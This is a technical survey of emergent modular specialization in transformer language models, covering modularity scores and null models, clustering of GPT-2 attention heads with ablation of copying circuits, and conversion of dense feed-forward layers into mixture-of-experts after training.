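# Emergent modular specialization in large transformer language models

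## What counts as a module in a transformer, and how it is measured

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Training adjusts its weights, often many billions of them, to improve its predictions. Nobody specifies which weights should handle French and which should handle arithmetic, but groups of neurons, attention heads or other parts may still come to do distinct work. This is called emergent modular specialization. The practical question is whether people can then divide a model into parts worth studying or running separately, and whether this gets easier or harder as models grow.

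### The parts of a transformer

A model first turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, with d in the thousands for a large model. The vector passes through a stack of layers that each add to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. The additions come from attention heads and feed-forward layers. For each position in the text, an attention head computes a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones, so heads carry information between tokens. A feed-forward layer works on each position separately.

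The feed-forward layer matters most here, because it splits into a plain sum. With small constant terms left out, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) gives a formula that amounts to this:

FF(x) = f(x·k₁) v₁ + f(x·k₂) v₂ + … + f(x·kₙ) vₙ

Here x is the incoming vector and each term is one neuron. Neuron i takes the dot product of x with its input weights kᵢ. The function f turns the result into the neuron's activation. One example of f is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The activation sets how much of the output weights vᵢ is added to the residual stream. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same sum and gives the usual number of neurons per layer as four times d. Many recent models use a gated variant, which computes the activation by multiplying two such dot products, but the layer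 is still a sum over neurons.

A layer's output is a sum over its neurons, so dividing the neurons into groups, in any way, does not change what the layer computes. A partition is therefore not evidence of modules by itself. It becomes interesting only when one can skip most of the groups on a given token, either because their neurons are inactive or because the prediction does not depend on them.

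Neurons are also better candidates for grouping than the coordinates of the residual stream. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that applying an invertible transformation to such a space and undoing it in the weights that follow changes the coordinates without changing what the model computes. The function f breaks that symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. This makes meaningful features more likely to align with single neurons during training, but doesn't guarantee it.

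A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single feed-forward layer with a set of smaller ones, the experts, and a router that picks among them. The router holds one vector of weights per expert. It takes the dot product of each vector with the layer's input x to get a score, converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and keeps the k largest. The layer's output is the sum of the k chosen experts' outputs, each multiplied by its share. With 64 experts of equal size and k = 8, a token uses an eighth of the expert neurons, whereas in a dense model every token uses all the feed-forward neurons. Developers usually add a term to the training objective that spreads tokens across experts, because otherwise the router tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest nearly untrained.

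"Emergent" means different things in MoE and dense models. The designer of an MoE model fixes the boundaries of the experts before training, so only what each expert does can emerge, such as whether it handles Python, punctuation, or an arbitrary mixture. In a dense model, the boundaries have to emerge too. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) draw a similar distinction between research that builds modular structure into an architecture and research that looks for it in networks that were not built to have it.

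In a middle case, the trainer leaves the architecture alone but rewards modularity. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, gave each neuron of a small game-playing network a position in space and penalised long connections. Distinct modules formed for moving along different axes. The researchers created the pressure to form modules but did not specify which module should handle which axis, so that assignment was emergent.

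### Three claims under one word

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, compare modularity to artistic beauty, which people value without being able to define it. Much of the confusion arises because the word is used for three different claims. Structural modularity means that connections are denser or stronger within groups than between them, by more than chance would predict. Functional specialization means that a unit or group responds mainly to one kind of input or task. Causal separability means that disabling one group harms one function but not the others. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reserves "modular" for very pronounced functional specialization, regardless of how the units are connected, whereas a network scientist would start with the connections.

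A network can have causally separable functions without showing specialization in its activity or modules in its wiring. Suppose neurons a and b feed two later neurons, r = a + b and s = a − b, and the network computes a code score r + s and a French score r − s (omitting the nonlinear function for simplicity). The code score equals 2a and the French score equals 2b, so the two are causally separable: deleting a reduces the code score to zero without changing the French score, and deleting b does the reverse. Yet a and b may be equally active on code and on French, in which case recordings of their activity would show no specialization. Every connection also has strength 1, positive or negative, so the wiring gives no basis for dividing the network into modules.

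If the wiring stays the same but a fires only on code and b only on French, recordings of activity will show two perfect specialists. Yet deleting them changes nothing if other neurons, active on all text, already supply whatever the final prediction needs. This is a realistic concern, since *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reviews cases where an ablation (switching off chosen units) leaves behaviour unchanged because redundant pathways compensate. A network can also have a completely modular structure without specialization or separability, as when two blocks of neurons have no connections between them but both receive all the text and each contributes half of every prediction.

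That last network is artificial, but trained networks can come close to it. Béna and Goodman built two densely connected subnetworks of 100 neurons each and gave each its own handwritten digit. The whole network had to output one digit or the other, depending on whether the digits had the same parity. In principle, the subnetworks needed to exchange only a single bit. Béna and Goodman varied the number of connections between the subnetworks and measured specialization in three ways. On two of the three measures, specialization began to rise only once fewer than 1% of the possible cross-connections remained.

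In a later version with 25 neurons per module, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) again found that specialization rose sharply only when the modules were almost completely separated. Modules also specialized much less when both received the same input, as happens in a transformer, where all the neurons in a layer take the same residual stream as input. These are toy recurrent networks, so the thresholds should not be carried over to language models, but the warning about inferring function from wiring still applies.

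The usual standard for causal claims is double dissociation, which Saha and colleagues take from neuroscience. Disabling group A must harm only function A, and disabling group B must harm only function B. Meeting one condition is not enough. If deleting some neurons ruins the model's mathematics but spares its French, mathematics may simply be the more fragile skill, one that any damage of that size would harm. That explanation becomes much less plausible if deleting a second group ruins French but spares mathematics.

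### Scoring groups and overlaps

The standard score for structural modularity is Q. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, explains why one cannot just count the connections that cross between groups: putting every unit in one group gives zero crossings and says nothing. What matters is having fewer crossings than chance would produce. Take a graph with m connections, and call the number of connections at a unit its degree. Then

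Q = sum over groups of [ (connections inside the group) / m − (total degree of the group / 2m)² ]

The subtracted term approximates the share of connections that would fall inside the group if one rewired the graph at random while keeping every unit's degree the same.

Two triangles joined by one edge have seven edges, three inside each triangle plus the bridge. The degrees in each triangle are 2, 2 and 3, which add up to 7, half of the total of 14. With the triangles as groups, Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. Moving one end of the bridge into the other group lowers Q to about 0.12, and putting all six units in one group makes it exactly 0. For g groups of equal size, Q cannot exceed 1 − 1/g, so the maximum for two groups is 0.5 and 0.36 is fairly high. Yet Béna and Goodman's networks showed little or no specialization at a similar value, Q = 0.35.

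For a neural network, the same formula works with connection strengths in place of counts, usually after dropping the signs of the weights. Dropping the signs can hide separable structure, as it does in the a-and-b network above, where the separability depends entirely on the signs. Without them, the network is a graph in which every unit on one side connects to every unit on the other, and *Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) lists graphs of that kind among those where no partition scores above 0.

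Maximizing Q can also miss small groups in large graphs. McDiarmid and Skerman prove that a piece of the graph with no links to the rest and fewer than √(2m) connections always stays whole in the best-scoring partition, however obvious its internal divisions. In a graph with 50 million connections, that threshold is 10,000. Two distinct clusters joined only to each other, by a single link, would stay together if they had fewer than 10,000 connections in total.

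Newman also distinguishes community detection from graph partitioning. In community detection, the number and size of the groups come from the data, and finding no good division is an acceptable result. In graph partitioning, the user sets the group sizes beforehand, as when an engineer spreads tasks over a fixed number of processors, and the algorithm returns its best division even if no good one exists. Cutting a trained layer into, say, 16 equal experts is partitioning in this sense, so the result is not evidence that the layer already contained 16 groups.

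Another measurement compares two sets of neurons, such as those most important for code and those most important for law. Jaccard overlap is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It runs from 0 for disjoint sets to 1 for identical ones, and the overlap expected by chance depends heavily on set size. Suppose each set holds 1,000 of a model's million neurons. Two random sets would share one neuron on average, out of 1,999 in the union, so chance overlap is about 0.05%. A measured overlap of 5% would mean about 95 shared neurons, far more than chance, although the percentage alone could suggest that the sets are almost completely separate. If each set held half of the model's neurons, chance overlap would be about a third.

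### Why every score needs a null model

A null model is the chance baseline for a measured structure. Q already has one built in, but a positive value is not enough to show real modules, because researchers report the best partition they could find among an enormous number of possibilities. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo showed in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* that even random graphs can reach high modularity, because searching for the best partition picks out patches that are slightly denser by chance. McDiarmid and Skerman report that in large random graphs where every unit has exactly three connections, the best partition almost always scores at least 0.667, well above the score for the two triangles, even though these graphs have no communities.

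The usual baselines test different things:

- A random partition keeps the network and assigns units to groups by lot. For Q this is a poor comparison, since McDiarmid and Skerman show that its expected score is below zero, so nearly any optimised partition beats it. In an ablation study it is indispensable: deleting 500 "code neurons" means little until one has also deleted 500 others.
- A shuffled graph keeps each unit's degree and rewires the rest. The researcher then reruns the whole search on it, so that both scores have had the same benefit from searching.
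- An untrained network has the same architecture and random weights. It shows how much of the structure was there before any learning.

Q also depends on how many connections the graph keeps. In a random graph where every unit has r connections, the highest possible Q is almost always below 2/√r, which is 0.2 when r is 100. Pruning a neuron graph to its few strongest links therefore raises the Q expected by chance, so researchers need to prune the shuffled graph in the same way.

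An untrained network is the baseline that studies most often omit, and I think it is the most revealing one for claims about function. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test of a randomly initialized BERT, an early language model, on 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors could still predict, to some extent, whether a review was positive. Random weights preserve a lot of information about which words went in, and that is all the classifier needs. Neurons that favour one language could appear in an untrained network for the same reason.

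Searches for subnetworks have a similar problem. Béna and Goodman note that even a network with random weights contains subnetworks that perform well, which can be found just by choosing which weights to keep. They checked that the subnetworks they found in trained networks did substantially better than those in random ones.

### Superposition, and what a useful partition would allow

The main reason to doubt that neurons fall into clean groups is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a counting argument that if there are more features than neurons, they cannot each have their own neuron, so some neurons must respond to several. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks, including one trained to store five features in two dimensions. It kept only the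 two most important features when all five were active most of the time, but kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature also registers on each neighbour at about 0.31 of its strength, an error that is tolerable if features are rarely active together. This makes it hard to partition neurons by domain. A code feature and a French feature seldom occur in the same passage, so a network can store them in the same neurons with little interference, and those neurons belong to no single group.

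It is less settled how far this applies to real language models. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what to generalize from their toy networks. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to re-express activations as a larger set of features. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. This suggests that neurons are a reasonable unit of study, but finding a small set for one task does not show whether different tasks use disjoint sets. Superposition also does not rule out separable functions, since two functions can share all their neurons and still occupy different directions in activation space.

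A useful partition would let someone work with one part and lose little by ignoring the rest. A researcher's account of that part would stay accurate when other parts changed. Someone running the model on text from a group's domain could compute only that group's share of the feed-forward sum and lose little prediction accuracy. If one of 16 equal groups sufficed for legal text, the feed-forward layers would need a sixteenth of their usual computation there. Requiring a group to suffice without the others is stricter than requiring it to pass an ablation test, which deletes the group to see whether the model needs it. A group can easily be necessary without being sufficient. Even a good part would not be self-contained, because its input comes from a residual stream that every earlier layer has added to. In practice, running one part nearly always means running it together with the attention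 heads and any other components the parts share.

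## Clustering weights and attention heads as a graph

Searching the weights for useful parts takes the least compute, because a researcher can do it without running the model on any text. The search needs a graph, an algorithm that divides it into clusters, and a chance baseline to compare the result against. Much of the method comes from work on small image classifiers, and it needs several changes to suit a transformer.

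### Clusters in image classifiers

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, made every neuron a node. They joined two neurons in adjacent layers by an edge whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. For convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, the nodes were channels (the output of one filter over the whole image). They scored a partition by its normalized cut, or n-cut:

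n-cut = sum over groups of (edge weight leaving the group) / (total edge weight at the group's neurons)

A low n-cut means the groups are well separated. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection weight that leads out of the group.

Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is infeasible for large graphs, so *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (Filan et al., 2020) uses spectral clustering, which solves an easier version of the problem. Let A be the matrix of edge strengths and D the diagonal matrix of each neuron's total edge strength. The algorithm computes the k eigenvectors of D⁻¹(D − A) with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron, and a small eigenvalue means that strongly connected neurons get similar numbers. These numbers give each neuron k coordinates, and k-means then groups neurons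 that lie close together. In a graph made of two disconnected halves, for example, all the neurons in one half would land on one point and all those in the other half on another. The method is classed as graph partitioning rather than community detection because the user chooses k.

As a baseline, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer and reran the whole search, usually 50 times per network. Shuffling destroys the arrangement of the weights but keeps their sizes and the number of zeros.

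Some of their clearest results came from networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on handwritten digits with dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) and then pruned until 90% of the weights were zero. When divided into ten clusters, these networks had an average n-cut of 6.69, against 7.42 for their shuffled versions, and all ten networks had a lower n-cut than all 320 of their shuffles. The effect is statistically solid but small. About 67% of the connection weight at a typical cluster's neurons still led out of the cluster, compared with 74% after shuffling, so a cluster can't safely be studied in isolation.

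The result also depended on how the network was trained. Six large classifiers trained by other researchers on the ImageNet photo collection were each more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffles. But mid-sized networks trained on a smaller set of photos were reliably more clusterable than their shuffles only if Filan and colleagues used both dropout and pruning. Without pruning, these networks were no more clusterable than at initialization.

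Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things in parallel. They tested this with images of two digits side by side. When the digits were unrelated and the label was the last digit of their sum, networks were more clusterable than copies with shuffled weights, by a wider margin than when both digits were always the same. But training on a simple mixture of two datasets, which is a closer analogy to a language model, gave ambiguous results.

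None of this shows that the clusters do anything in particular. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether they do. They clustered both the weight graph and a graph of correlations between neurons' activations, then split each cluster by layer. They compared each piece with 19 random sets of the same number of neurons from the same layer. A piece counted as important if switching it off hurt accuracy, and as coherent if its neurons responded to the same features of the input.

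Clusters ranked as unusually important more often than expected by chance, but the typical cluster was not always more important than a random set. So a few clusters seem to matter a great deal while many are ordinary. The clusters were also reliably more coherent than random sets, except when the feature was the class of the image. Class is probably the closest thing in these networks to a domain, so this exception is a reason to doubt that clustering weights will reveal a "law module".

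### What changes in a transformer

In these classifiers, a single weight joins two neurons, but feed-forward neurons in different layers of a transformer are connected only through the residual stream. The strength of the connection from neuron i to a later neuron j is therefore the dot product kⱼ·vᵢ of j's input weights and i's output weights, ignoring the normalization step in between. Every neuron has such a connection to every neuron in every later layer. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, has 36,864 neurons and about 623 million such connections. Hardly any of the dot products are exactly zero, so researchers have to decide which connections are strong enough to count.

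The edge strengths are partly arbitrary. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights by ten and dividing its output weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged, but it changes a graph built from absolute weights, along with the graph's n-cut and Q. The value and output matrices of an attention head can be rescaled in the same way. Dividing each set of weights by its length removes the problem, but then a neuron with tiny output weights counts as much as one with large output weights.

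The Louvain method is the usual way to maximize Q. It starts with every node in its own group and moves nodes one at a time into whichever neighbouring group raises Q the most. When no move raises Q, it merges each group into a single node and repeats the process on the smaller graph. Unlike spectral clustering, Louvain determines the number of groups itself. Layer order causes a problem, however, because the chance term in Q assumes that any two nodes could be connected, but two neurons in the same layer can never feed each other.

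Soligo and colleagues had this problem with their small game-playing networks, where Louvain groups covered too few layers and ignored the direction of information flow. To fix it, they set the input nodes aside at first and merged adjacent groups for as long as a combined score improved. The score added the share of weight inside groups to the groups' agreement with a second partition, which was based on correlated activity. Merging raised the share of weight inside groups by 16.8% and the agreement by 33.7%. Part of the first gain is automatic, because merging two connected groups makes the weight between them internal. The networks had only two hidden layers of 32 neurons, so the method is untested at anything like the scale of a language model.

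### The head graph of GPT-2

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, dealt with the shared stream and the rescaling problem by scoring every pair of components with one number:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

The earlier component writes to the stream through the matrix W, the later one reads from it through the matrix R, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. C ranges from 0 to 1, and rescaling R or W does not change it. For two neurons, C is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the earlier neuron's output weights and the later neuron's input weights. If the two components had random orientations, the average of C² would be exactly 1/d, which is 1/768 for GPT-2 small.

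Most neuron pairs in GPT-2 small have cosines at that chance level, but Wang found 140,927 pairs with a cosine of at least 0.2, where 14 would be expected by chance. Only 2,066 pairs reach 0.5, so strong one-to-one connections involve at most 11% of the neurons. Wang worked with the attention heads instead of trying to divide the neurons into communities.

GPT-2 small has 144 heads in 12 layers. A head forms a query at the current position and compares it with keys at that position and earlier ones. The strength of each match determines how much of that position's value the head carries over. An earlier head can influence a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values, so Wang scored each pair of heads in different layers three times. The 9,504 such pairs give 28,512 candidate links.

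About 47% of the candidates scored at least two standard deviations above chance, compared with 2% in an untrained model of the same shape, so training clearly produces these connections. But a graph that keeps nearly half of all possible links is useless for finding groups. Wang therefore measured how far each candidate scored above the median for candidates of the same type (query, key or value) and the same distance in layers, then applied a procedure meant to keep false selections below 5%. This left 1,051 links, or 3.7% of the candidates.

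Wang estimated the spread of each peer group from medians so that extreme pairs would not inflate it. An ordinary standard deviation would have removed 61% of the links. The graph is best read as the most extreme part of a much denser web, and the links it omits still exist in the model. It also omits all the pairs that score significantly below chance, which Wang calls avoidant and which make up 65% of the value connections. These pairs might help show where modules begin and end, but the partition does not use them.

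For the clustering, Wang connected two heads if at least one of their three links survived, and weighted the connection by the number that survived. The resulting graph has 717 connections among 133 heads, and the other 11 heads have none. Louvain divided the 133 heads into five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, with Q = 0.283. Each community spans at least eight of the twelve layers, so the communities are not just groups of heads from neighbouring layers.

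Louvain's result depends on the random order in which it visits the nodes, so Wang ran it with ten seeds. Nine runs gave five communities and one gave six. Agreement with the first partition averaged 0.84 and never fell below 0.67, on a scale where 1 is identical partitions and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Some of the heads have known functions. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model copy what came after it. Name-mover heads copy the right name to the end of a sentence that mentions two people. In all ten runs, the five strongest induction heads and two of the three name-mover heads fell in the same community, the one with 30 heads in the main partition. Five heads drawn at random from the 133 would all land in the same community about once in 440 draws. The result is less surprising than those odds suggest, because the induction heads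 are all in layers 5 to 7 and do similar work, so they probably have similar connections. Still, Wang recovered the grouping without running the model, which is notable.

### Is Q = 0.283 more than chance?

Wang reports chance baselines for the links and for the ablations, but none for Q. Published formulas make a rough check possible. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo estimate the best Q that a search can find in a random graph with S nodes, in which every pair has the same probability p of being linked:

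Q ≈ (1 − 2/√S) × (2/(pS))^(2/3)

The 133 heads form 8,778 pairs, of which 717 are connected, so p is 0.082 and pS is 10.9. The first factor is 0.827 and the second is 0.324, which gives Q ≈ 0.267. In *When are networks truly modular?*, Reichardt and Bornholdt derived a different formula, 0.97 × √((1 − p)/(pS)), which gives 0.282 for the same graph.

The score alone is not evidence that GPT-2's heads form modules. The observed 0.283 is almost exactly the score expected for a graph with no communities, and the range across the ten runs, 0.264 to 0.285, includes both estimates.

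It doesn't prove the opposite either, because the head graph differs from these random graphs in ways that push the estimate in both directions:

- The connections have unequal strengths (391 of strength 1, 318 of strength 2 and 8 of strength 3). Scattering unequal strengths at random creates more accidental clumps. Carrying them through Reichardt and Bornholdt's derivation raises the chance estimate to roughly 0.30.
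- Some heads in the earliest layers have far more connections than others. Experiments in *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* show that the chance value of Q follows the average of √k divided by the average of k, where k is a node's number of connections. For a fixed average, unequal numbers make that ratio smaller, so they lower the estimate.
- The formulas describe the best possible partition, and Louvain often stops short of it. On a random graph Louvain would probably score somewhat below the formulas.

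A proper test would run Louvain on rewired copies of the head graph that also keep the distribution of strengths and the rule that links run from earlier to later layers. This would take little compute because the graph has only 133 nodes.

The agreement between seeds is somewhat better evidence than Q. A random graph tends to have many different partitions with nearly the same score, so separate runs on such a graph would probably disagree more than these did. But that expectation also needs checking against rewired graphs.

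### What happens when a community is removed

Ablation can show that a group matters, whatever its Q. Wang gave GPT-2 a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. No model can predict the first block, but one that copies can predict the repeat almost perfectly. The loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token) was 12.61 on the first block and 0.21 on the repeat, and the difference measures copying. Wang then replaced the output of chosen heads with its average value, which removes the information it carried about the particular input.

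Freezing the 30-head community destroyed 94.7% of the copying benefit. Freezing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer destroyed a median of 1.9% and at most 4.9%. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%, so a substantial part of the copying mechanism lies outside the heads that researchers would pick by observing behaviour.

One of the other 25 heads attends to the previous token and feeds the induction heads. Freezing it alone removed only 1.9% of the benefit, and freezing the remaining 24 removed 13.5%, but freezing all 25 removed 72.9%. The heads evidently back one another up, so testing them one at a time would have missed most of them. This is a strong practical argument for studying heads in groups.

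Wang repeated the experiment on other models. In the table, the five induction heads are those with the strongest induction behaviour in each model. The random sets are the same size as the community but contain none of its heads.

| Model | Heads in community | Share of all heads | Copying lost without the community | Copying lost without the five induction heads | Copying lost without random outside heads |
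|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 21% | 94.7% | 60.8% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 12% | 93.4% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 26% | 108.5% | 3.6% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 22% | 101.3% | 63.7% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 | 17% | 86.2% | 60.0% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 43% | 97.1% | 41.3% | 2.9% |

Values above 100% mean that the repeated block became harder to predict than the first. GPT-Neo provides no evidence for modules, because removing random heads does similar damage, and Wang treats it as a caveat. The result is clearest in GPT-2 medium, where an eighth of the heads do nearly all the copying. In Pythia-2.8B, the heads outside the community hardly affect copying, but the community makes up 43% of the model, so studying it or running it alone saves little work.

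The experiment also falls well short of a double dissociation, because Wang ablated only the community whose function was already known and measured one specific skill. Freezing the 30 heads in GPT-2 small also raised its loss on ordinary text by 0.51, so the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about 40%. Some of that drop is probably due to impaired copying, which helps with ordinary text too, but the heads may also do other things.

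The heads also depend partly on neurons. Wang ranked GPT-2's neurons by how strongly they connect to the induction heads and froze the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons. This removed 19.5% of the copying benefit, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. Freezing only the top 100 removed 0.6%. The supporting role is therefore spread across many neurons, none of which are included in the head community.

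### Grouping heads by behaviour

The older approach starts from what heads do on text. Voita and colleagues summed up their 2019 study of attention in its title, "Specialized heads do the heavy lifting, the rest can be pruned". Wang's results complicate that claim for copying. The five heads with the clearest induction behaviour make up 1.3% of the heads in GPT-2 medium, and removing them reduces the copying benefit by only 4.7%, because other heads take over. But the cutoff of five is arbitrary, and a fairer comparison would use the 47 heads of the community and the 47 with the strongest induction behaviour.

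Another way to use behaviour is to group heads that are active together. Wang describes a 2026 study by Xu that clusters heads this way, then compares ablating the clusters with ablating matched random sets. Weights show which heads could pass information to each other on any input, whereas joint activity shows which heads are active at the same time on a particular collection of text. Two heads can be active together without exchanging information, and a strong connection in the weights may carry little on most inputs. Wang makes the second point about the communication map, which charts possible connections and does not measure their use.

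Different groups of heads also read from and write to the same residual stream. Wang looked for directions in the stream that many heads use, and picked the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about the token. Deleting those two of GPT-2 small's 768 directions removed 92.3% of the copying benefit, almost as much as freezing the 30 heads, but raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6, about three times as much as freezing did. Freezing the heads was therefore more selective, at least in GPT-2 small, where Wang tried both. In Pythia-6.9B, deleting two of 4,096 directions removed 89.5% of the benefit and raised the loss on ordinary text by 8.6, leaving the model barely able to predict text.

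## Dividing feed-forward neurons into experts after training

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, and Wang's head communities do not divide the neurons in these layers. A researcher can divide them by recording which neurons in a trained dense model are active together and grouping each layer's neurons into experts accordingly. This doesn't change the model's behaviour until a router starts skipping experts. The model's accuracy with experts skipped is a weaker test of the partition than it may seem.

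### Grouping neurons that fire together

*MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) worked mainly with T5, a family of Google language models in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output. T5 uses ReLU, so an inactive neuron contributes exactly zero and can be skipped without losing accuracy. In a fine-tuned T5-Large, which has 700 million parameters, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons. But the active neurons change with the input and are scattered across the layer, and hardware processes whole blocks of neurons far more efficiently than scattered ones. *MoEfication* therefore aimed to put neurons that activate together in the same block.

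Every pair of neurons in a layer gets a score:

co-activation(n, m) = sum of hₙ(x) × hₘ(x) over all inputs x for which both are positive

Here hₙ(x) is neuron n's value before ReLU. Two neurons with values 2 and 3 on the same token add 6 to their score, and two neurons that never fire together score zero. The formula has no equivalent of the chance term in Q, so a neuron that fires strongly on nearly every token gets strong links to most of the others, even if its firing is unrelated to theirs.

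The neurons and their scores form a graph, which Zhang and colleagues divided with an algorithm that Karypis and Kumar published in 1998. The algorithm merges strongly linked neurons into "super-neurons" until the graph is small enough to search. It cuts this smaller graph in two, then swaps super-neurons between the halves as long as a swap reduces the weight of the links that cross the cut. Each round of cuts doubles the number of groups, so seven rounds give 128. Finally, the algorithm breaks up the super-neurons and swaps individual neurons in the same way.

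In T5-Large, this split each layer's 4,096 neurons into 128 experts of 32 neurons. Equal sizes let the experts run quickly in parallel, but setting the number and size of groups in advance makes this graph partitioning in Newman's sense, and the algorithm would return 128 groups from any layer. Very little co-activation occurred between groups, less than 0.1% in the decoder layers of a model fine-tuned to judge film reviews. However, this result was not compared with one from a shuffled graph, and a decoder that only outputs a one-word verdict probably processes too little variety for the figure to mean much.

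The alternative, which needs no text, is to cluster the neurons by their input weights, using a version of k-means that keeps all clusters the same size. Neurons with similar input weights get similar dot products with any input x, so they should tend to fire together.

A router then has to pick experts for each token. Ideally it would pick those with the largest total activation, but finding them requires computing every neuron first, which saves no computation. Zhang and colleagues used this ideal selection as an upper bound. Their practical router was a small two-layer network trained on recorded input vectors to predict each expert's total activation. They also tried a router that needs no training and compares the input vector x with the average of an expert's input weights.

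The table gives T5-Large's accuracy when each token uses 20% of the neurons. The tasks are judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and answering questions from reading exams (RACE).

| Groups | How the router chooses | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | Uses all neurons | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Co-activation | Ideal choice | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
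| Co-activation | Trained router | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| Co-activation | Average weights | 92.2 | 81.4 | 71.0 |
| Weight clusters | Ideal choice | 95.5 | 88.8 | 80.9 |
| Weight clusters | Trained router | 95.9 | 87.5 | 78.7 |
| Weight clusters | Average weights | 86.7 | 66.3 | 63.6 |
| Random | Ideal choice | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| Random | Trained router | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Random | Average weights | 90.3 | 75.9 | 56.7 |

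When experts are chosen ideally, random groups come within 2.2 points of the full model on every task, so most of the accuracy does not depend on a good partition. This is because the budget allows many more experts than the active neurons would need if they were grouped well. On SST-2, about 2.5% of T5-Large's neurons are active at a time, or roughly 100 out of 4,096. If they were perfectly grouped, they would fit into four experts, but the 20% budget allows 26. Even if the active neurons were spread randomly across the 128 experts, the best 26 would hold more than half of them, and the ideal choice favours the most strongly active ones.

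Co-activation groups beat random groups by more when the trained router chooses the experts (1.3, 3.4 and 4.0 points) than when the choice is ideal (0.4, 1.8 and 0.8 points). So the main benefit of the grouping is that the right experts for each token are easier to predict. Using fewer neurons, say 5%, would have been a harder test of the groups themselves.

Across the T5 family, using 10% to 30% of the feed-forward neurons preserved over 95% of the original accuracy, and larger models needed a smaller share. Using 20% of its neurons, T5-Large lost an average of 1.5 points across ten datasets, and fine-tuning the output weights reduced the loss to 0.3 points. Using a quarter of the neurons doubled the speed on a CPU but raised it by only 20% on a GPU.

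Each of these results concerns a single task, because Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model, built the co-activation graph and trained the router on the same dataset. The experiments therefore can't rule out that a sentiment classifier running on a fifth of its neurons needs the same fifth as a model that answers exam questions. Within a single task, the router in T5-Small chose some experts for more than 80% of inputs and others for fewer than 10%. The inputs that reached a rarely used expert resembled one another, while those that reached the busiest experts had little in common. This looks like a shared core with specialists around it rather than a layer made of equal, independent parts.

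### Averaging the weights to make a router

Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023), in *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, took up the simplest version of this method. They clustered the input weights, which they call key vectors, and used each cluster's average as its router weights. The score of an expert is then

x · (average of its key vectors) = average of x·kⱼ over its neurons j

This score is the average value of the expert's neurons before the activation function. It takes almost no computation, but negative values lower an expert's score even when the activation function would turn them into zero. An expert with one neuron at 8 and 31 neurons at −1 has an average of about −0.7, so it would rank below an expert whose neurons are all at −0.5, even though the second expert contributes nothing under ReLU. The average-weights rule in the table above differs only in dividing out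 the lengths of the vectors, so it probably does so badly for the same reason.

Qiu and colleagues wanted to know whether dividing a model into experts helps it learn a new task, not whether it saves computation. They converted one or two layers near the end of each model into 64 experts, used 16 or 32 of them for each token, and fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The average score on eight language tasks rose from 84.35 to 85.09 for BERT-Large and from 84.61 to 85.45 for GPT2-XL. With 256 experts, Llama-30B gained 0.9 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

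The clusters seem to capture something, because random groups with the same kind of router did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. But the gain came from the effect on training, since it remained when Qiu and colleagues switched all the neurons back on after fine-tuning and disappeared when they fine-tuned the ordinary model and divided it only afterwards. They suggest that skipping experts blocks neurons that would otherwise interfere with learning the task. This helps fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that any expert works well alone. The method also stopped helping when they applied it to many layers. With every second layer of GPT2-XL converted, the average on five tasks was 78.17, compared with 78.87 for the standard model.

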